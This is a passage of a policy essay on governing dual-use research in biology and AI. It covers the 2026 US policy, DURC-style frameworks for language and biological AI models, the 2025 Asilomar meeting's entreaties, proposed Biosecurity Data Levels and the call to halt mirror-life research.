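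Both criticisms may be right, because every version has relied on researchers to judge whether their own work falls into broad categories. They had little reason to refer their work when a referral mostly meant delay. A missed referral can now cost a laboratory years of funding, which gives them a reason to avoid the whole area.

### What the 2026 policy does about AI

The policy does not prohibit in silico research, which is done entirely on computers, "unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a security risk. Researchers may therefore build AI models of biology and use them to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that would meet its definitions, even if the agent was designed on a computer. The White House Office of Science and Technology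 Policy will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

The 2024 policy had gone slightly further. It encouraged institutions to voluntarily review computational models that could directly enable someone to design a new agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funded the work. The 2026 policy has no equivalent.

There is a good argument for prohibiting only the laboratory work and not the computer design. A design on a computer infects nobody, and the models that produce it can also help to develop medicines. But the prohibition applies only to people who want federal money, so somebody else could still produce what was designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other technology leaders and scientists asked lawmakers to require screening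 of online orders for synthetic DNA, which would also cover buyers who had never applied for a grant.

Scientists have already used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that nobody should extend this to viruses that infect more complex life without safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded team that designed such a virus would face review or refusal only when it planned to make one.

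### Two adaptations for AI models

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) rewrites each of the board's seven categories from 2007 for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Disrupted immunity becomes the failure of fact-checking and society's other defences against false content. A wider range of hosts becomes a wider range of attackers, because cheap models let more people attempt fraud or hacking. Greater susceptibility becomes people's growing dependence on AI-written text.

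In Grinbaum and Adomaitis's scheme, evaluators would run standard tests for deliberate abuse, and independent people would try to provoke unintended harm. The developer would publish the results when it released the model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also recommend better training data, watermarks on AI output, and rules for sharing responsibility among developers, suppliers and users. They write that DURC status does not mean prohibition, so a bad result would not automatically stop anything. They value the status partly as a symbol that society takes these systems seriously.

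Several of the translations are loose, and the new list is much less selective. The Fink committee picked out a small part of biology for review, while Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC). That doesn't help a reviewer decide which projects need attention. Their advice on testing is more useful, and would be sensible even without the comparison to biology.

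The Center for Health Security (2025), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, kept closer to the original subject by focusing on biological AI models, which developers train on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design biology. Its researchers began with the dangers biologists had already identified in experiments and asked which of them a model could help someone bring about. They call these abilities "capabilities of concern" and give priority to the few that could lead to a pandemic, such as helping to design a new pandemic-capable variant or recreate an extinct pathogen.

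Evaluators would test for these capabilities before a developer deployed the model, leaving time to add safeguards. The center proposed that Congress pass a narrow law to develop evaluation standards with advice from government and industry. The law would also extend federal DURC oversight to in silico research and private companies. A bad result could block a release, because the aim is to prevent the development and deployment of models with the most dangerous capabilities.

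The category of increased transmissibility shows how far apart the versions are.

| Version | What would count | Who checks, and when | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | An experiment that would make a pathogen more transmissible | Local biosafety committee, before the work starts | Approval, changes or refusal |
| 2024 policy | The same, with a stricter tier for transmissibility in people | Institution and funder, before funding and during the work | Funding with a safety plan, or no funding |
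| 2026 policy | The same, in one category with stability and ability to spread | Researcher, institution and funder, with an independent body for uncertain cases | No federal funding |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | A language model that can disguise malicious code, or produce harmful text faster than people can control it | Evaluators and independent testers, with results out at release | Public warning |
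| Center for Health Security | A biological AI model that could help someone to design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic | Evaluators, before deployment | Safeguards or a blocked release |

In the Johns Hopkins version, transmissibility still means the spread of disease, so biologists can use what they already know to write the tests. The word has become a metaphor when applied to language models, and biologists' decades of experience with pathogens are little help in measuring disguised code.

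### Screening a model instead of an experiment

The Fink committee's review depends on knowing beforehand what an experiment might produce. AI developers often don't know what a model will be able to do, and they can test it for dangerous abilities only after creating it. Anthropic's safety levels, for example, rely on such tests.

Dangerous results can also be hard to predict in biology, though the problem is milder than in AI. The Australian researchers did not expect their virus to kill vaccinated mice, although the Fink committee thought that earlier studies had made greater virulence predictable. Later American policies therefore cover research under way as well as the original proposal. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must keep checking their work, stop immediately if it may meet the definition of prohibited research, and report it within 24 hours. An AI developer could similarly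 test a model at intervals during training and stop if a dangerous ability appeared. Some scientists would act earlier, by limiting access to the most sensitive biological data.

Funding is a harder problem for large language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that DURC rules work mainly through public grants, while the major developers rely on private money. In biology, the Fink committee wanted a review that covered everyone, but 22 years later the government only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow its policy, and says that stopping all such research would take a new law. If lawmakers copied the biological system as it stands, they would leave out the biggest AI companies.

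The same objection is weaker for biological AI models, because university researchers with public grants build many of them. The government could have required a review of such models as a condition of funding in 2026, but it chose to monitor the field instead.

One reply to the problem of timing is that developers can test a model between training and release, when they can still add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. Biologists often have less control over their results because, as the Fink committee noted, news of a finding spreads through conferences and conversations well before publication. Lawmakers can also require tests from companies that take no public money. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties directly on the makers of general-purpose models.

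This reply is convincing for dangers that testers know how to look for. But a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested if the testers asked in the wrong way, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn of unforeseen misuses. Testing before release also doesn't prevent theft or misuse inside the company. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, the developer can't take them back if a danger is discovered later.

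Biological models leave another chance to prevent harm, because someone has to order DNA and work in a laboratory before a design can infect anyone. Using a language model for fraud or hacking often involves no such step, so more depends on testing the model before release.

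## The 2025 Spirit of Asilomar meeting and its statements on AI

About 300 people met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 to mark fifty years since the recombinant DNA conference. The meeting was called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, and this time the agenda included AI. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists the organisers as the institute, Rice University and Stanford University. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice, led the planning.

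Nearly everyone at the 1975 conference was a molecular biologist. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Campos told the 2025 participants their meeting was partly an attempt to grapple with criticisms of the first. The organisers brought in social scientists, policymakers, company researchers, journalists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, along with 60 younger researchers known as Next Generation Leaders. A few people from the original controversy also came, including Janet Mertz, whose planned experiment had started it, and Stanley Cohen, who had voted against the 1975 statement.

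Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who helped chair the AI discussions, told Michigan Public (2025) that leaving the matter to experts was appropriate in 1975, when very few people did such work. The tools have since become cheap and widespread, and Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide.

Participants worked on five themes: pathogens and biological weapons; AI and biotechnology; synthetic cells; the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory; and the future of biotechnology, including the public's part in it.

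### Twenty-seven entreaties

The meeting covered so many subjects that participants could not agree on one statement, or even on one for each theme. Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering who took part, recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that they drafted nearly 30 texts and discussed them online after going home. The organisers called the texts entreaties, or earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign without accepting every word.

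An entreaty needed at least 30 participants, about a tenth of the total, as authors or endorsers. Twenty-seven met this threshold, and Rice had archived them by June 2025, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. They include a video from a workshop on Indigenous biotechnology, *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025), and *On Trust* (Kong, 2025), in which Kong recalls hoping for an agreement to give up some kinds of research and concludes that the field needs trust most.

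Large majorities approved the 1975 statement, but nine-tenths of the people at the 2025 meeting might not have supported a given entreaty. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) adds that the biologists of 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn their promise into a rule, whereas people who sign an entreaty only ask others to act, so a regulator has no promise to ratify.

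That goes a little too far, because a regulator can adopt a good request as easily as a promise. NIH found the 1975 statement useful largely because it matched particular precautions to particular experiments. Cobb thinks the entreaties on specific technologies are detailed enough to be a starting point for regulation, but finds the broader ones more aspirational.

### What the AI entreaty asks for

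Cobb calls the entreaty on AI the most detailed of all. The three chairs of the AI theme, Yana Bromberg, Russ Altman and Imperiale, led the work on it. As Bromberg summarises it in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, AI should greatly speed up useful discoveries, but it could also cause accidents and help people to develop biological weapons. Rice's account includes these proposals:

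- guardrails built into new AI applications, to make harmful outputs rarer and easier to trace
- screening that can recognise dangerous molecules designed with AI, including ones unlike any known hazard
- confidential logs of orders for synthetic biological molecules
- a system of access levels, inspired by laboratory biosafety levels, that would sort AI models by the risk they pose

The paper does not treat access levels as enough alone, and suggests adding watermarks, encryption and checks on users. One working group also wanted separate rules for each stage of development, from data access to deployment, because each stage has its own risks.

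AI developers would be mainly responsible for the first proposal, and companies that make DNA for the next two. Cobb reads the appeals on specific technologies as implicitly addressed to leading scientists, funders and governments. Neither the abstract nor Rice's account specifies a deadline, an enforcement body or the level of capability at which a rule would apply. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) describes the recommendations as non-binding.

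Bromberg also acknowledges that many of the possible guardrails do not exist yet or have not been properly evaluated. The 1975 statement relied on an unfinished safeguard too, the weakened bacteria, but it required experiments that needed those bacteria to wait until they were available. The proposals that Rice lists include no such requirement.

Participants disagreed about how dangerous AI was. In *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*, Kosmehl (2025) reports that some considered it hype, while others already used it and worried that "bad actors" would use their freely available tools to make pathogens. Some saw no new risks, and a small group opposed any regulation. Only two of the four planned working groups on AI met.

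Margaret Karembu, director of ISAAA AfriCenter and one of the few African participants, joined an AI session and found people concerned about who would own the next generation of models. Writing for the center, she recalled participants saying it was still unclear how to govern the models fairly, or what risks, "if any", came from the DNA sequences the models generate.

### Complaints about speed and selection

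Naomi Kosmehl attended as a Next Generation Leader from Save Our Seeds, a group critical of genetically modified crops. She had expected scientists to examine the risks of their own work, but found them preoccupied with the public's lack of trust in biotechnology. Some sessions turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When someone suggested refusing money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, people laughed politely and one replied that they would have no projects left.

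Kosmehl also noticed that participants expected danger to come from malicious outsiders and hardly ever from themselves. Her observation is easy to believe, since several of the 1975 organisers had seen the same habit in their colleagues. Her general criticism that the meeting put speed ahead of scrutiny is harder to judge from one person's experience of parallel sessions. Cobb remembers participants spending several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms, after someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency had a framework for this and learned that it did not. But he agrees with Kosmehl that hardly anyone criticised the industry's focus on profit.

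Other critics objected before the meeting was over. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised an open statement from 49 organisations and 41 individuals, who rejected the meeting as "a closed-door event of screened participants". Several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied but did not get in. The organisers chose who could take part, though reporters from *The New York Times*, *Nature* and other publications attended.

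Campos's opening address partly answered such critics. He said people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation, and he invited participants to find a different spirit in meeting face to face. The address acknowledged the complaint about elitism but did not explain why particular critics were left out. In 2026 Campos returned to the question of who gets a say, in an essay about the Cambridge hearings of 1976, which Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes. The residents on the Cambridge review board could influence binding local rules, while the guests at Asilomar in 2025 could only make requests.

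Kosmehl thought that participants from the Global South had no part in structuring the working groups. However, Karembu chaired the group on communication and community, which concluded that the people meant to benefit from biotechnology had done less than its developers to shape discussion of it. Abugu (2025), a Nigerian-trained plant scientist who attended as a Next Generation Leader, took a similar view, writing that public engagement must leave room for dissent and that scientific jargon shuts people out. She found no consensus at the meeting but valued the disagreement.

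Some contentious subjects hardly came up, including gene editing of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In 1975 the organisers had kept difficult subjects off the agenda. Cobb writes that the 2025 organisers had specifically highlighted the virus experiments, but the participants talked about other things.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The AI entreaty's call for control over access to data has since become a much more specific proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) described as expanding on the entreaty. Four of the 12 authors had joined the entreaty, including Imperiale and Altman, who had led it. In an interview with Lawfare, two of the 12 also discussed the proposal's origins in the anniversary meeting.

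More than 100 researchers endorsed the earlier entreaty, which did not contain the detailed scheme, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

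| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on users' identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
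| 4 | Changes that enhance such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way.

The case for controlling data is that safeguards on a model are easy to undo. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect people. Participants in the data working group heard that, within a month of the model's publication, a user had trained it on such viruses and posted the result online. Without that data, Evo 2 had performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the people who wrote the framework later ran their own test and found that adding the missing data improved the model's predictions.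 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the ability it gained as modest.

The boundaries between the levels are less certain. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues assume that the most dangerous data link a virus's genes to what the virus does, but they concede that several models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If that approach works widely, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data.

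The restrictions would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, who signed the AI entreaty and has written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative about managed access, argues that removing information already online would probably fail and could harm public health. She adds that most of the data needed to train future models does not exist yet.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal overall but objects that controls could slow the response to a new disease. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials recognise an outbreak, but the response could still be slow in the first days, and scientists might also need restricted data on related viruses.

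The proposal departs furthest from the 1975 model on enforcement. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues consider it inappropriate for scientists to regulate themselves from start to finish in this area. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with rules that apply to all scientists regardless of who pays them. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone could appeal. If Congress is slow, NIH could write the first version of the rules, as it did for recombinant DNA.

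The board would have to write much clearer definitions. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists what results are "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities.

No government or company is known to have turned an entreaty into a rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has published a framework for tiered access to biological AI models, but Yassif describes managed access as an idea the organization had already championed. The technology leaders' 2026 request for screening of synthetic DNA orders overlaps with the entreaty, but the overlap alone doesn't show that the meeting influenced them.

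American agencies are gathering biological data under the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI on large scientific datasets. In a 2026 memo, EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, urged the government to build managed access into a national data system and warned that the agencies' efforts lacked coordination.

### The call to halt work on mirror life

In December 2024, two months before the anniversary meeting, scientists called for research aimed at creating mirror life to stop until they understood the risks better. This was the closest recent parallel to the 1974 moratorium. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things generally use only one. Mirror molecules might make longer-lasting medicines, but a whole mirror organism might evade immune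 systems and spread through people or ecosystems.

As in 1974, researchers proposed to give up a line of work before it had hurt anyone. But the experiments deferred in 1974 were already easy to do, while Chan and colleagues report that nobody has made a mirror organism and that mirror bacteria may be decades away. The proposal therefore shows that biologists can take a distant risk seriously, which the 1975 conference did not show. Researchers would also be giving up less, because no company has a mirror organism to sell. Cobb argues that this early stage is the right time to debate a technology, and that for AI the financial interests are already too large.

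AI could shorten the time needed to build a mirror cell by helping to design mirror molecules and the machinery the cell would need, although current models have little data on mirror biology to learn from.

People who take the danger of mirror life seriously disagree about whether to ban research on it. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of participants at a meeting on the subject. None thought that creating mirror life would be free of risk, but 27 per cent supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating it, 31 per cent opposed a prohibition and 42 per cent were unsure. Eighty per cent agreed that governments should already be considering regulation.

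The 2025 Asilomar meeting discussed mirror life under synthetic cells, and Cobb lists rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable among the reforms outlined in the entreaties. Bossu quotes another entreaty, in which the signatories accepted that some experiments should never take place and that "red lines" should define them. The 1974 letter went further by naming the experiments, and the 2026 US funding ban likewise names the creation of mirror organisms.
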